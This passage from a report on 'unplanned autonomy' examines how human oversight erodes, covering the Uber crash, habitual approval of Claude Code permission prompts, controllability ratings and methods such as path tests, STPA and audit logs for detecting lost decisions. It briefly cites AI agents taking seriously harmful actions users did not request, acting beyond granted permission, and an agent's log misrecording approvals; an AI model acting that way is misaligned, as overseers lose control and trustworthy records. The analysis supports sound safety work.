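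The tablet reduced the work of recording, but the second operator had also helped keep watch, and would probably have noticed the person in the driver's seat watching a television show. NTSB investigators found that removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one and took away a layer of protection. They did not establish that a second operator would have prevented the crash. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it returned to two operators and added a camera system that chimed if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

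In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) used the crash to build a framework of social and technical causes. Macrae coded 48 public documents, including official findings, Uber's safety reviews and press reports, and grouped the causes into five sources of risk. Several patterns from three of these sources apply well beyond cars.

| Source of risk | Pattern | At Uber | How it could arise with the email assistant |
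|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | "Vigilance dependencies": safety relies on a person's constant attention | The operator had to catch whatever the software missed | The employee has to catch every bad draft |
| Organisational | "Invisible automation": people cannot see what the system is doing | No alert marked the start of the suppression | The employee cannot see which messages a queue has resent |
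| Organisational | "Supervisory degradation": an organisation weakens its arrangements for supervision | One operator replaced two, and nobody routinely checked attention | The company gives the employee a second inbox to review |
| Technological | "Hazard masking": the technology hides signs of danger | A new classification discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions | A summary of the draft leaves out the promise of a refund |

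The other two sources are epistemic, such as testing faster than an organisation can learn from the results, and cultural, such as pursuing narrow public measures of performance. Macrae's framework helps to explain why a decision point can weaken without any change to the software. Uber's staffing decision changed who was watching, and an engineer comparing two versions of the code would not have found that change.

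One accident can suggest causes but cannot show how common they are, and Macrae describes the framework as provisional. Macrae's later study, *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (2024), drew on 40 interviews with 35 people who develop, manage, use or regulate AI in English healthcare. Macrae sorted the answers using the same five sources as a starting point. The study shows the framework can organise evidence from another field, but it does not independently test whether these are the right five.

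### Habitual approval

Uber's operator was supposed to watch continuously, whereas a coding agent that asks permission stops and waits for an answer. This should be safer, because the action cannot go ahead while the person is looking elsewhere, but the person may answer without thinking.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Even careful reviewers might approve that many, because most commands are probably safe. A better test of carelessness is how often users approve commands they should refuse.

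Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated, but thought the study was about coding and didn't know it concerned approvals. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if approval becomes a habit.

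The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also ran the study to support a change to its product. Still, real users would have to be several times more careful for the permission prompt to be a strong safeguard. And 62% of users have at some point reduced the number of prompts they see, either by turning off permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for the type of command that can control the whole computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off.

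The frequency and content of approval requests may matter as much as the user's character. The same users who reject 3% of requests to run a command reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans are easier to judge than single lines of code, and users see them less often. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rate is not evidence that they would spot a dangerous one.

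In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The automatic check had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. In a separate analysis of real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so the mode alone may not explain the difference.

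Auto mode openly replaces many human decisions with an automatic check, which Anthropic assessed before making the mode the default, so the resulting autonomy is planned by the definition used here. The earlier arrangement, in which a person approves each command, is more worrying if a company's safety case assumes careful review while that person approves nearly everything. The automatic check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

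### Supervising by interrupting

However, a person can be in charge without approving every step, just as a manager can be in charge without approving every sentence an employee writes. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code switch to full automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. This may be because beginners approve each action beforehand and so don't need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

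This is plausible for software, where a user can run the program and usually undo a mistake. The rise in interruptions is also evidence that experienced users haven't simply stopped paying attention. But users don't always interrupt to supervise. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing information or a correction. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance.

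Interrupting also works only if the person notices in time. Of nearly a million actions that Anthropic sampled from other companies' products, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Stepping in late may be good enough for most of the rest, but a person has to decide on the irreversible ones before the system acts. Anthropic argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they would cause friction without necessarily improving safety. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would fit that argument and give people far fewer prompts to approve out of habit.

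### How a safety rating takes credit for the driver

Weak supervision creates a hazard directly when a person fails to stop a bad action. It can also create one years earlier, during design, because engineers often build a component to a lower standard when they count on controllability, meaning that someone will be able to step in and prevent harm. Boeing, for example, expected pilots to correct MCAS.

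ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its developers had human drivers in mind, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate it on three scales: how severe the injuries could be (S), how often the car is in that situation (E) and how easily people could avoid the harm (C). The three ratings together determine an integrity level. The lowest level, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, and the rest run from A to D, with D for the highest risk.

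Suppose a lane-keeping function could suddenly steer the wrong way on a motorway. The crash could kill someone, so severity is S3, the highest rating. Cars spend a lot of time on motorways, so exposure is E4, also the highest. The level then depends only on how easily the driver could prevent the crash.

| Controllability | Share of drivers who could avoid the harm | Level with S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|
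| C1, easy to control | At least 99% | B |
| C2, normally controllable | At least 90% | C |
| C3, difficult or impossible to control | Less than 90% | D |

If drivers hold the wheel and can easily steer back, the engineers may rate a steering error C1 and build the function to level B. If an update then stops reminding drivers to hold the wheel, or drivers learn from experience that they can safely look away, the same error becomes C3, which calls for level D. The steering function itself has not changed, but its level is now two levels too low. Level D requires more rigorous design and testing, and its target for dangerous random hardware failures is ten times stricter than level B's.

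Unplanned autonomy leaves a function built to too low a standard when its original rating stays in use after the driver's role has changed. That rating was correct for a car with an attentive driver.

#### The assumptions behind the rating

Monkhouse's doctoral thesis, *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (2022), traces controllability in car safety to European research projects of the early 1990s. Engineers usually rate controllability by judgement, drawing on their knowledge of the function and of how cars handle. Monkhouse considers this workable for an industry whose products evolved slowly and whose steering wheels and pedals barely changed for a century. These judgements assume that the driver is always in control, knows what is going on around the car and can carry on if a failed function shuts itself down. More automation undermines these assumptions, and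 shutting down a failed function is not safe if nobody is ready to drive.

The assumption can even be part of a component's technical limits. Monkhouse quotes an example of a target for engine control: the car must not accelerate by more than 1.5 m/s² above what the driver has asked for, for longer than one second. A fault that adds 1.4 m/s² stays within this target however long it lasts. A driver who notices will lift off the accelerator or brake. If nobody reacts for ten seconds, the extra speed is:

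1.4 × 10 = 14 m/s ≈ 50 km/h

The target is sensible with a driver and far too loose without one.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, describe the same problem for companies that add self-driving equipment to an ordinary car. Such a company takes over every duty that the original engineers assigned to the driver, including some that have little to do with choosing a route. Drivers press harder on the brake pedal when power assistance fails, keep control after a tyre bursts and find somewhere to stop when the headlights go out. The original safety analysis may depend on drivers doing all of this, but the company may never have seen that analysis, in which case it has to guess what its system must be able to do.

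Koopman and colleagues write about companies that know they are removing the driver. With unplanned autonomy, nobody looks for the driver's hidden duties, because the system officially still has a driver. A company could have every document from the original analysis and still not know that the assumptions in it had become false.

A system's past record can hide defects too. A companion text, *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019), calls this the "human filter" pitfall. Its example is an emergency braking system that works badly on tight bends. Human drivers usually slow down for such bends, so the defect doesn't appear in accident records. A self-driving car that takes the bends faster would expose it. The email assistant's clean record has the same flaw if the employee deleted the bad drafts before anyone counted them.

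ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions, but in unplanned autonomy every part may work as specified. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a working system misinterprets its surroundings. It proposes the same scales for rating them, so the ratings still give credit for the driver's ability to prevent harm. ISO 26262 also defines harm as physical injury to people. Koopman (2024) proposes a broader concept of loss, including damage to property and the environment and harm to society. An office assistant would need something similar, since its mistakes are more likely to cost money than to injure anyone.

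### Other hazards

A person can be alert, informed and willing to step in but still have too little time. Uber's self-driving system sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react. Software can leave even less time, since an agent may send a payment or delete a file before a notice appears on the user's screen. Engineers therefore have to compare how long it takes for harm to become unavoidable with how long ordinary people, including those looking elsewhere, need to notice, understand and act.

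Operators may not know that a function exists, as the Lion Air pilots did not know about MCAS. Unplanned autonomy makes this more likely, because designers who do not realise that a system can act alone have no reason to describe that behaviour in a manual or train anyone to stop it. Operators may then correct the effects without finding the cause. For example, a clerk might keep correcting a customer's address without knowing that another program restores the old one every night.

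Two systems in a car can send conflicting commands to the same actuator, just as call waiting and call forwarding can conflict. The Volvo that Uber converted had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. Volvo's braking therefore switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

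Turning off Volvo's system was an understandable way to resolve a feature interaction with Uber's, but it removed a safeguard and made the car depend more heavily on an operator who was not watching. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority in which circumstances, so both could stay on.

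When human supervision fails, responsibility can be unclear. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It also listed contributing factors: Uber assessed risks poorly, oversaw its operators weakly and did too little to prevent complacency, the pedestrian chose to cross where she did, and Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient. These findings are compatible because a person can neglect a job that the company also designed badly. But the person nearest the controls is the easiest to blame, and a company that blames only that person may hire a replacement without fixing the job.

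Koopman asks who is responsible for negligent behaviour when a system has no human operator, and who checks that conditions are suitable for it. Unplanned autonomy makes both questions harder, because an operator exists on paper and everyone else can assume that this person is responsible and is checking. The user may have agreed to less than the system does. Matt Robb allowed Muse to send messages, and it invited a buyer to his home. At the company with the email assistant, the log records an employee's approval for every message. A manager investigating a wrongly promised refund would see from the log who pressed "send", but not that this person had stopped reading the drafts.

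## Finding unplanned autonomy before release

A log can reveal the wrongly promised refund only after the customer has received it. An engineer could have found the message's route before anyone switched on automatic sending. But most published methods for assuring autonomous systems would not have prompted an engineer to look, because they are applied only after somebody has called a system autonomous.

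### Guidance that starts with a declaration

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a UK-based professional network, publishes safety objectives for autonomous systems. The working group that wrote them deliberately left "autonomous" undefined, assuming that "generally speaking, it is easy to identify whether a specific system is autonomous". That is probably true of a driverless car, but it was not true of MCAS, and the supplier of an email assistant would have even less reason to call its product autonomous.

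One of the objectives requires developers to identify and justify every part of a system's behaviour that depends on "autonomy-enabling techniques", either by tagging requirements from the top down or by flagging components from the bottom up. The working group mainly has AI and machine learning in mind, so an engineer who followed this advice would flag the email assistant's language model but miss the scheduler, an ordinary timer that lets the assistant act alone.

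SASWG's later version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), keeps the focus on machine learning, according to its abstract. It still covers the assurance of autonomous systems, so it too relies on somebody having identified a system as autonomous. The group's web page, the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group*, directs readers to the 2022 version. McDermid and colleagues instead complain that the club's guidelines, and others like them, generally lack objective criteria for judging compliance.

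The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is more detailed but also starts from an agreed concept for an autonomous system. It leaves the system's conventional parts to ordinary safety analysis. The July 2026 version mainly revised the verification stage and did not change this starting point. John McDermid and Mark Nicholson, who helped introduce the idea of accidental autonomy, are among its authors.

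SACE would still help a team that applied it to drafting alone. The team would have to record how the assistant and the employee divide responsibility, and anyone who later proposed automatic sending could see that it contradicted the record. SACE also has firm requirements on interactions and changes:

- Engineers break each operating scenario into steps, mark where the system needs information or makes a choice, and identify what it may interact with at each step, including things that have nothing to do with its task.
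- If they change the design to prevent a dangerous failure, they must repeat the failure analysis in case the change has introduced another one.

These requirements cover one system before deployment. The guidance excludes safety work done once the system is in service, so it does not cover a setting that an employee changes six months after installation. It also does not explicitly address groups of collaborating systems.

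SACE's model of changes between operating states reflects a different view of the problem. In the model, a system can be operating autonomously or not, and inside or outside the conditions for which engineers have assessed its autonomy. If a system starts to operate autonomously outside those conditions, the guidance labels the change "Should never happen; system error in detection or processing". The email assistant made this change at nine o'clock on the first morning of the schedule, without an error in any component.

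A team that does not consider its system autonomous will use ordinary safety standards, which have the opposite weakness. Hugues and Cancila (2022) point out in *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS* that such standards assume a person can make the final judgment and take control. A team applying them to the drafting aid would count on an employee whom the schedule has removed. *Interaction deviations*, from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, covers the remaining possibility, a problem that arises between components and can't be found by examining each one alone, but its entry under "Practical guidance" reads "To be determined".

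### The path test on the email assistant

The path test applies to any system that can act, so it needs no declaration. An engineer draws the components, adds a link wherever one component can start or feed another, and notes whether anything on that link waits for a person. Before the schedule is added, the email assistant has seven links.

| Link | What happens | Does it wait for a person? |
|---|---|---|
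| 1. Inbox → drafter | A new message starts a draft | No |
| 2. Drafter → drafts folder | The assistant saves the draft | No |
| 3. Drafts folder → employee | The employee opens the draft | Yes |
| 4. Inbox → employee | The employee opens the message and writes a reply unaided | Yes |
| 5. Employee → outgoing queue | The employee presses "send" | Yes |
| 6. Outgoing queue → mail server | The queue passes on the message for delivery | No |
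| 7. Mail server → outgoing queue | A rejected message returns for another attempt | No |

Two paths lead from the inbox to a sent message:

- inbox → drafter → drafts folder → employee → outgoing queue → mail server
- inbox → employee → outgoing queue → mail server

Both go through the employee. Link 7 lets a message be retried, but only after the employee has pressed "send". Link 7 would bypass the employee if the queue fetched the latest draft for each attempt instead of resending the text the employee had approved.

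The schedule adds two links. At nine, the scheduler collects everything in the drafts folder (link 8) and puts it in the outgoing queue (link 9). Neither waits for a person, and there is now a third path:

- inbox → drafter → drafts folder → scheduler → outgoing queue → mail server

The two original paths still exist, with the "send" button working as before.

Listing paths by hand soon becomes impractical. A process with ten stages in a row and two alternative links at each has only 20 links but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. A faster method is to delete every human decision point from the diagram and see whether the trigger still connects to the action. With the employee deleted, the original assistant has no route from inbox to mail server, but the scheduled one does. A program can check this by following each link once, however many paths there are. It should delete only the steps that wait for a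 person's choice. If the employee just receives a copy of each message, deleting that step would hide a route that doesn't need the employee's decision.

The diagram does not show whether anyone planned the third path. The supplier's documents describe only a drafting aid, and customers may act on a wrong promise, so this path is unplanned autonomy.

### What the diagram leaves out

The test depends on an accurate diagram, and design documents are a poor basis for one. At Knight Capital, a diagram drawn from the 2012 plans would have left out Power Peg, which the company considered retired. An engineer can find more links by examining the running system to see which accounts each program can log in to, which jobs start on a schedule, and which old functions the software can still call. For a language model, the diagram needs a link to everything the model's tools and logins allow, whether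 or not anybody expects the model to use it. The form for correcting orders, which could also pay refunds, should therefore be on the diagram from the start.

Some connections between components are physical. Ding and Hu's heater caused a window to open by warming the air. Hugues and Cancila describe a delivery robot whose navigation and exploration software may drain the battery that the robot needs to complete its delivery. The diagram shows such connections only if an engineer thinks to add the room's temperature or the battery as a component.

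Links also differ in how much they allow. Raising the refund limit from $20 to $200 adds no link, and neither does using a message template that happens to contain the seller's address. Writing the limits and permitted contents beside each link would at least make such changes visible.

The diagram also does not change when the employee stops reading the drafts. To find that weakness before release, engineers need a method that examines both whether a decision exists and how it could go wrong.

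### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method that treats an accident as a failure of control. It grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on system safety, and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets it out. The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests that STPA may suit autonomous systems, since many of them use autonomy as part of a control loop. It also suits systems that nobody calls autonomous, because analysts ask the same questions about every controller, whether it is a person, a timer or a language model.

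**The first step is to define the losses and hazards.** For the email assistant, one loss is that the company pays money it does not owe. A hazard that could lead to this loss is a message in the outgoing queue that no person has read. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that no message may enter the queue until a person has read and approved it.

**2. Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows what each controller can command and what information it gets back. The employee sees each draft before pressing "send" to command the queue. The scheduler also commands the queue, but it receives only the time and the contents of the folder. The supplier controls the default settings, and a manager controls how many inboxes the employee has to handle. The analysts can already see that two controllers can release the same draft and that only one of them has any information about whether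 it is correct.

**3. Identify unsafe control actions.** Analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| How the command could be unsafe | The scheduler's command to release drafts |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The schedule skips a public holiday, and a customer does not get an urgent safety warning |
| The controller gives it when it is unsafe | The scheduler releases a draft that nobody has read |
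| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The scheduler releases a draft at nine, while the employee is still correcting it |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The scheduler keeps releasing replies about an offer after the company has withdrawn it |

**4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.** The scheduler releases unread drafts because it cannot tell them from read ones. The employee may leave a bad draft in the folder overnight, thinking that "waiting" means the assistant will hold it. Similarly misleading information contributed to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Hugues and Cancila recount that the operators' display reflected the command to close a relief valve, while the valve was still open.

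The analysts then write requirements that block these scenarios. For example, the scheduler may release only drafts that the employee has approved, and any later edit cancels the approval. Drafts could still go out at nine, but the employee would again decide whether each one is sent.

STPA would also reveal some causes of habitual approval. The manager is part of the control structure, so analysts can ask what happens if the manager assigns a second inbox and the employee no longer has time to read. But if analysts leave a controller out of that structure, none of the later steps will add it. STPA also doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, so a team with 200 scenarios still has to decide which to address first.

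### Analysing what passes between person and machine

A newer method concentrates on the handover of information between people and machines. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, published it in December 2025. "Left shifting" means moving the analysis to an earlier stage of a project. The person and the machine each get a loop of four activities (observe, orient, decide and act), and the analysts:

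1. draw both loops side by side;
2. mark each point where one side passes something to the other;
3. apply a general list of possible failures to each of these points;
4. rewrite the failures to fit the particular system;
5. trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list combines two sets of questions. The first covers whether a person might use the machine's output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. The second covers the output itself: how often it is acceptable, whether its errors form a pattern, whether it varies when the input is the same, whether a small change in input changes it greatly, how the machine handles uncertainty, and how well the machine works near the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

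Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented air traffic control system that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the sequence. The idea came from an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed an earlier chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency. In one of the failures they trace, the controller cannot understand the recommendation in time. The controller may ignore the system from that point on or accept its recommendations without understanding them. Tracing this failure backwards, they find that it could come from unusual data at the edge of the system's range or from a recommended sequence that keeps changing after small changes in the input.

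At the email company, the main handover happens when the assistant shows the employee a draft. "Misuse" would include pressing "send" without reading the draft. The analysts could trace this misuse back to causes such as long drafts, a heavy workload or months without an error, and forward to its result, the refund.

The method can overlook the schedule itself because analysts examine only the handovers that exist, and automatic sending removes one. Without the employee in the route, the list of possible failures gets shorter, so the system might look safer. Comparing the lists from before and after the change would show the missing handover.

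Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for the tracing step and do not claim that their questions are exhaustive. They have not shown that teams using their method find more problems than teams using another one. The method is best regarded as a structured set of prompts for engineers who already know that a person and an automated system will share decisions.

### Searching for interactions

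These diagrams and questions work well for a dozen components. A product with many optional features has too many combinations to discuss one at a time, so engineers use software to search them.

#### Model checking

In model checking, an engineer writes a simplified description of the system as a set of states and permitted moves, and states a property that must always hold. A program then explores every state that the system can reach. For the email assistant, the property could be:

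sent ⇒ approved

If the program finds a state in which a message is sent but not approved, it prints the sequence of moves that led there. With the schedule on, the sequence would be short: a message arrives, the assistant saves a draft, the clock reaches nine, and the draft goes out.

The language model is far too complicated to describe in this way, but the engineer can instead assume that the drafter may write any text and use any tool it has access to, in any order. If the property holds even then, it does not depend on the model behaving well. This approach also produces false alarms, because the program will report actions that the real model would hardly ever take.

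The number of possible states grows quickly with the number of messages. If each message can be in one of five states, ten messages have 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations. Engineers therefore simplify the model, for instance by following a single message, but this may remove the problem they are looking for. Hawkins and colleagues recommend using mathematical proof cautiously for autonomous systems and combining it with testing, because it is hard to show that the formal model represents the real system and its surroundings. A proof that no message goes out unapproved also does not show whether the employee read the messages they approved.

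#### Combinatorial testing

Engineers can also test the real product in a carefully chosen set of configurations. Ten on-off features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations, but six tests can cover every pair of settings. For any two features, the six tests include both on, both off, and each one on without the other.

| Test | Features switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
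| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

The design works because each feature is on in three of the last five tests, and no two features have the same three. Any two sets of three tests chosen from five must overlap, so any two features are on together at least once. Since the sets differ, each feature is also on at least once without the other. Both are off in the first test.

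If A is automatic drafting and B is the morning schedule, tests 2 and 3 will send a message that nobody has read. If the expected result is "the message arrives", both tests pass and the problem may go unnoticed. For the tests to fail, someone must already have written down that no message may go out unapproved, and thinking of that rule is a large part of finding the problem.

Six tests cannot cover every combination of three features, because three on-off settings have eight combinations. In this design, A, B and J are never all on together. If J lets the assistant pay refunds, the tests will never include a scheduled message that comes with an unapproved payment. Twelve tests can cover every triple, and larger groups need more. The method also covers only the listed settings, but an interaction may depend on timing or on the order in which someone switches features on.

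#### Search-based testing of driving features

Driving features interact through continuous quantities such as speed and distance, so a short list of on-off settings is not enough to test them. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures Using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2018) used a program to search for dangerous situations in a driving simulator. They tested two versions of an industrial self-driving system whose features included emergency braking, pedestrian protection, adaptive cruise control and traffic sign recognition. Several of these features could command the brakes or the accelerator at the same time, and integration rules determined which command the car carried out.

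Their program, FITEST, imitates evolution. It generates simulated traffic situations, runs them, scores the results, and then combines and alters the best ones to produce the next set. The score rewards a situation for coming close to any of three things:

- using a part of the integration rules that no earlier test has used;
- making the car break a safety requirement, such as not hitting a pedestrian;
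- making the rules discard a feature's safe command in favour of an unsafe one.

The last of these directs the search toward interactions between features. If pedestrian protection commands braking but the integration rules pass on an instruction to accelerate, each feature may have worked correctly, and the fault is in how the rules combine their commands.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared this combined score with two simpler ones from the software testing literature, one based on covering the code and the other on getting close to a failure. The search found more than twice as many interaction failures with the combined score as with either of the others. Engineers who knew the system confirmed that these were real faults, which they had not found by analysing the features and their requirements. This is good evidence that a guided search finds interactions that experts miss, although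 it comes from one industrial system tested in a simulator.

A search cannot show that it has found every failure. It also depends on a simulator that represents the relevant physics and on written safety requirements. FITEST searched for unsafe driving in features that were meant to act on their own, and did not look for missing human decisions. Engineers could probably adapt the scoring to do so, for instance by giving higher scores to test emails that get closer to the mail server without approval, but the study did not try this.

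#### Whether a complete search is worth the cost

Hugues and Cancila doubt that most companies have the resources to analyse every way in which AI and the machinery around it affect each other. They argue that a maker of household robots cannot take years over a design, as the nuclear industry can. They would rather make systems resilient enough to withstand behaviour that nobody predicted. They concede that the added protection can cause new problems. For example, a false alarm from a detector can make a system react to an attack that is not happening.

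Their argument has some force against searching all combinations of features, but it is much weaker against the path test, which might take an afternoon for a small office system. A sensible order is to start with the diagram, use STPA on any route where an action could do serious harm, and keep the searches that take the most work for products with many features or physical effects.

### Which claims a change reopens

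All of these methods describe a system as it was when it was analyzed. Engineers use change-impact analysis to find out which conclusions still hold after the system changes. They identify what the change affects, the safety-case claims that rely on it, and the further claims that rely on those.

Suppose the supplier had a small safety case for the email assistant when it first sold the product. The schedule would affect four claims differently.

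| Claim | Original support | After the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| An employee reads every message before it goes out | The "send" button is the only way into the queue | False |
| Wrong promises do not reach customers | The employee catches them | Unsupported |
| At least 99% of drafts are accurate | A test on old messages | Still true, but no longer good enough |
| The assistant cannot read staff records | A test of its permissions | Unaffected |

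The accuracy claim is the easiest to overlook because the change does not weaken the evidence for it. The supplier accepted 99% accuracy because it expected an employee to catch the errors. At 100 messages a day, about one is wrong, and after the change it goes to a customer. The same problem arises when a driver lets go of the wheel and the steering function was built to a lower standard because the driver was expected to hold it.

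An engineer can find such claims only if the safety case records what each one depends on. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to trace detailed safety requirements back to the system-level ones and explain why they preserve the original intent, so a cross-reference alone is not enough. In the email example, the claim "99% accurate" would need a note that it assumes a reader.

#### Two comparisons

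Some changes remove a decision only in combination. Suppose the supplier had been more careful and introduced automatic sending in two releases:

1. The first release adds a schedule that sends only drafts marked "approved". The employee sets the mark, so a person still decides on each message.
2. The second release sets the mark automatically on drafts that the software rates as safe. The employee can remove it.

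The reviewer of the first release correctly finds that the employee is still in control. The reviewer of the second release sees a change to a label, with no new link to the outgoing queue. But the assistant can now answer a customer without anyone's approval, which it couldn't do in the original product. To find this, the engineer has to repeat the path test on the whole system, not just the part that changed.

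The Safety Critical Systems Club addresses accumulated changes in its objectives on "adaptations", meaning changes to an algorithm already in use. If people need training or certification to use a system, developers should consider the combined effect of all changes since the last training or certification, not just the newest one. They should also make each change against a known baseline. But these objectives mainly concern the learned component. The working group expects normal engineering processes to handle changes to supporting software, which would include a scheduler.

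Each release also needs to be compared with the previous version, because a comparison with the original can miss the removal of a safeguard added in between. Suppose one release limits automatic sending to ten messages a day, the next allows sending to new customers on the grounds that the limit is in place, and a third removes the limit to improve performance. The original product had no limit, so the engineer would have to compare the third release with the second to see that the limit was removed and to find the claim that depended on it.

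Both comparisons normally begin when a supplier prepares a release. In the original example, the supplier released the schedule switched off, and the assistant became autonomous months later when an employee ticked a box. To catch this, the supplier would have had to run the path test with every optional setting on, and the company would have had to treat ticking the box as a change that needed its own review.

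## Detecting unplanned autonomy in service

If nobody reviews the change when an employee ticks the box, the next chance to notice it is in the company's records. An ordinary mail log would not help much, because it would look the same whether the employee or the schedule had sent the message. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log one from its user. It proposes fixing this with a credential that identifies both the agent and the person it acts for.

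### What the log has to contain

To tell whether a system acted on its own, an engineer needs to know what started each action, who approved it, which permission covered it and what components the system had at the time. Here are two possible log entries for the email assistant.

| Field | Message sent by the employee | Message sent by the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Component that started the action | "Send" button | Scheduler |
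| Time of the prompt | 14:31:28 | None |
| Specific approval | The employee, 14:32:10, for this text | None |
| Standing permission | None | "Send waiting drafts", granted 3 March |
| Software version and connections | 4.2, scheduler off | 4.2, scheduler connected to the outgoing queue |
| Action | Recipient, text and any amount promised | The same |

The log needs separate fields for specific approvals and standing permissions. Otherwise it might list the employee who switched on the schedule as the approver of every message. Recording the permission also helps users. Matt Robb learned only afterwards that "Allow Always" had covered a pickup at his home. Mint reports that Meta says Muse keeps an audit trail. Such a trail is most useful if each entry shows which permission allowed the action.

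The log also has to connect actions to one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a format that gives each task one identifier for the whole workflow and another for the task that called it. A program can follow these identifiers back to the last human decision. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says developers should also keep exact version numbers and a history of changes to the model and the code around it.

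*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a log this complete may contain personal data and details of access rights, which would attract attackers. Companies therefore delete logs, and Ezell and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. But human decisions may disappear from a system over months, so a company could delete the text of messages after 30 days and keep the times, versions and permissions for much longer.

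### Records that the agent does not write

An agent's own log may be wrong about approvals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email. The firm's agent emails a document to a press address, and the mail gateway records the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but this shows only that the interface logged a click under somebody's account. The firm's policy requires an approval for that recipient and that attachment on a separate authorisation server, and the server has none. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim.

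Proving the claim would take much more, because the firm would have to account for every email. Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until the firm specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. If a necessary record is missing, the verdict may have to be "undecidable". In the same example, an hour of the server's log is lost during a move to new storage, so nobody can tell whether a person approved an email from that hour.

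Digital signatures can show that nobody has altered the entries in a log, but not whether the agent left an action out. To find missing actions, the firm has to compare the log with a separate record from a system that every message must pass through, such as the mail gateway. Knight Capital could have caught its runaway orders by similarly comparing what entered its router with what left it.

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Zhao points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A supplier could therefore meet the logging requirement and still be unable to show who approved a message.

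### Four indicators and an invented log

Engineers can compute several warning signs from these records. Suppose a company logs 1,000 actions by its email assistant before an update and 1,000 afterwards. In each set, 600 are reading, searching and drafting, and 400 are sending messages to customers, which counts as consequential. Before the update, an employee approves most messages one by one, while a standing permission covers appointment reminders. The update extends that permission to anything the assistant classifies as routine.

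| Indicator | How to compute it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved share | Consequential actions without a specific approval, divided by all consequential actions | 40 / 400 = 10% | 300 / 400 = 75% |
| Approval time | Median time between prompt and approval | 40 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Average chain length | All actions, divided by specific approvals | 1,000 / 360 ≈ 2.8 | 1,000 / 100 = 10 |
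| Override rate | Messages the employee corrected, divided by all consequential actions | 36 / 400 = 9% | 8 / 400 = 2% |

The unapproved share is the most direct sign of lost decisions. Chain length measures how much the assistant does between human decisions, but the average can hide the longest chains. Anthropic reports that between October 2025 and January 2026, the median Claude Code turn stayed at around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

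#### Why a fall in overrides is ambiguous

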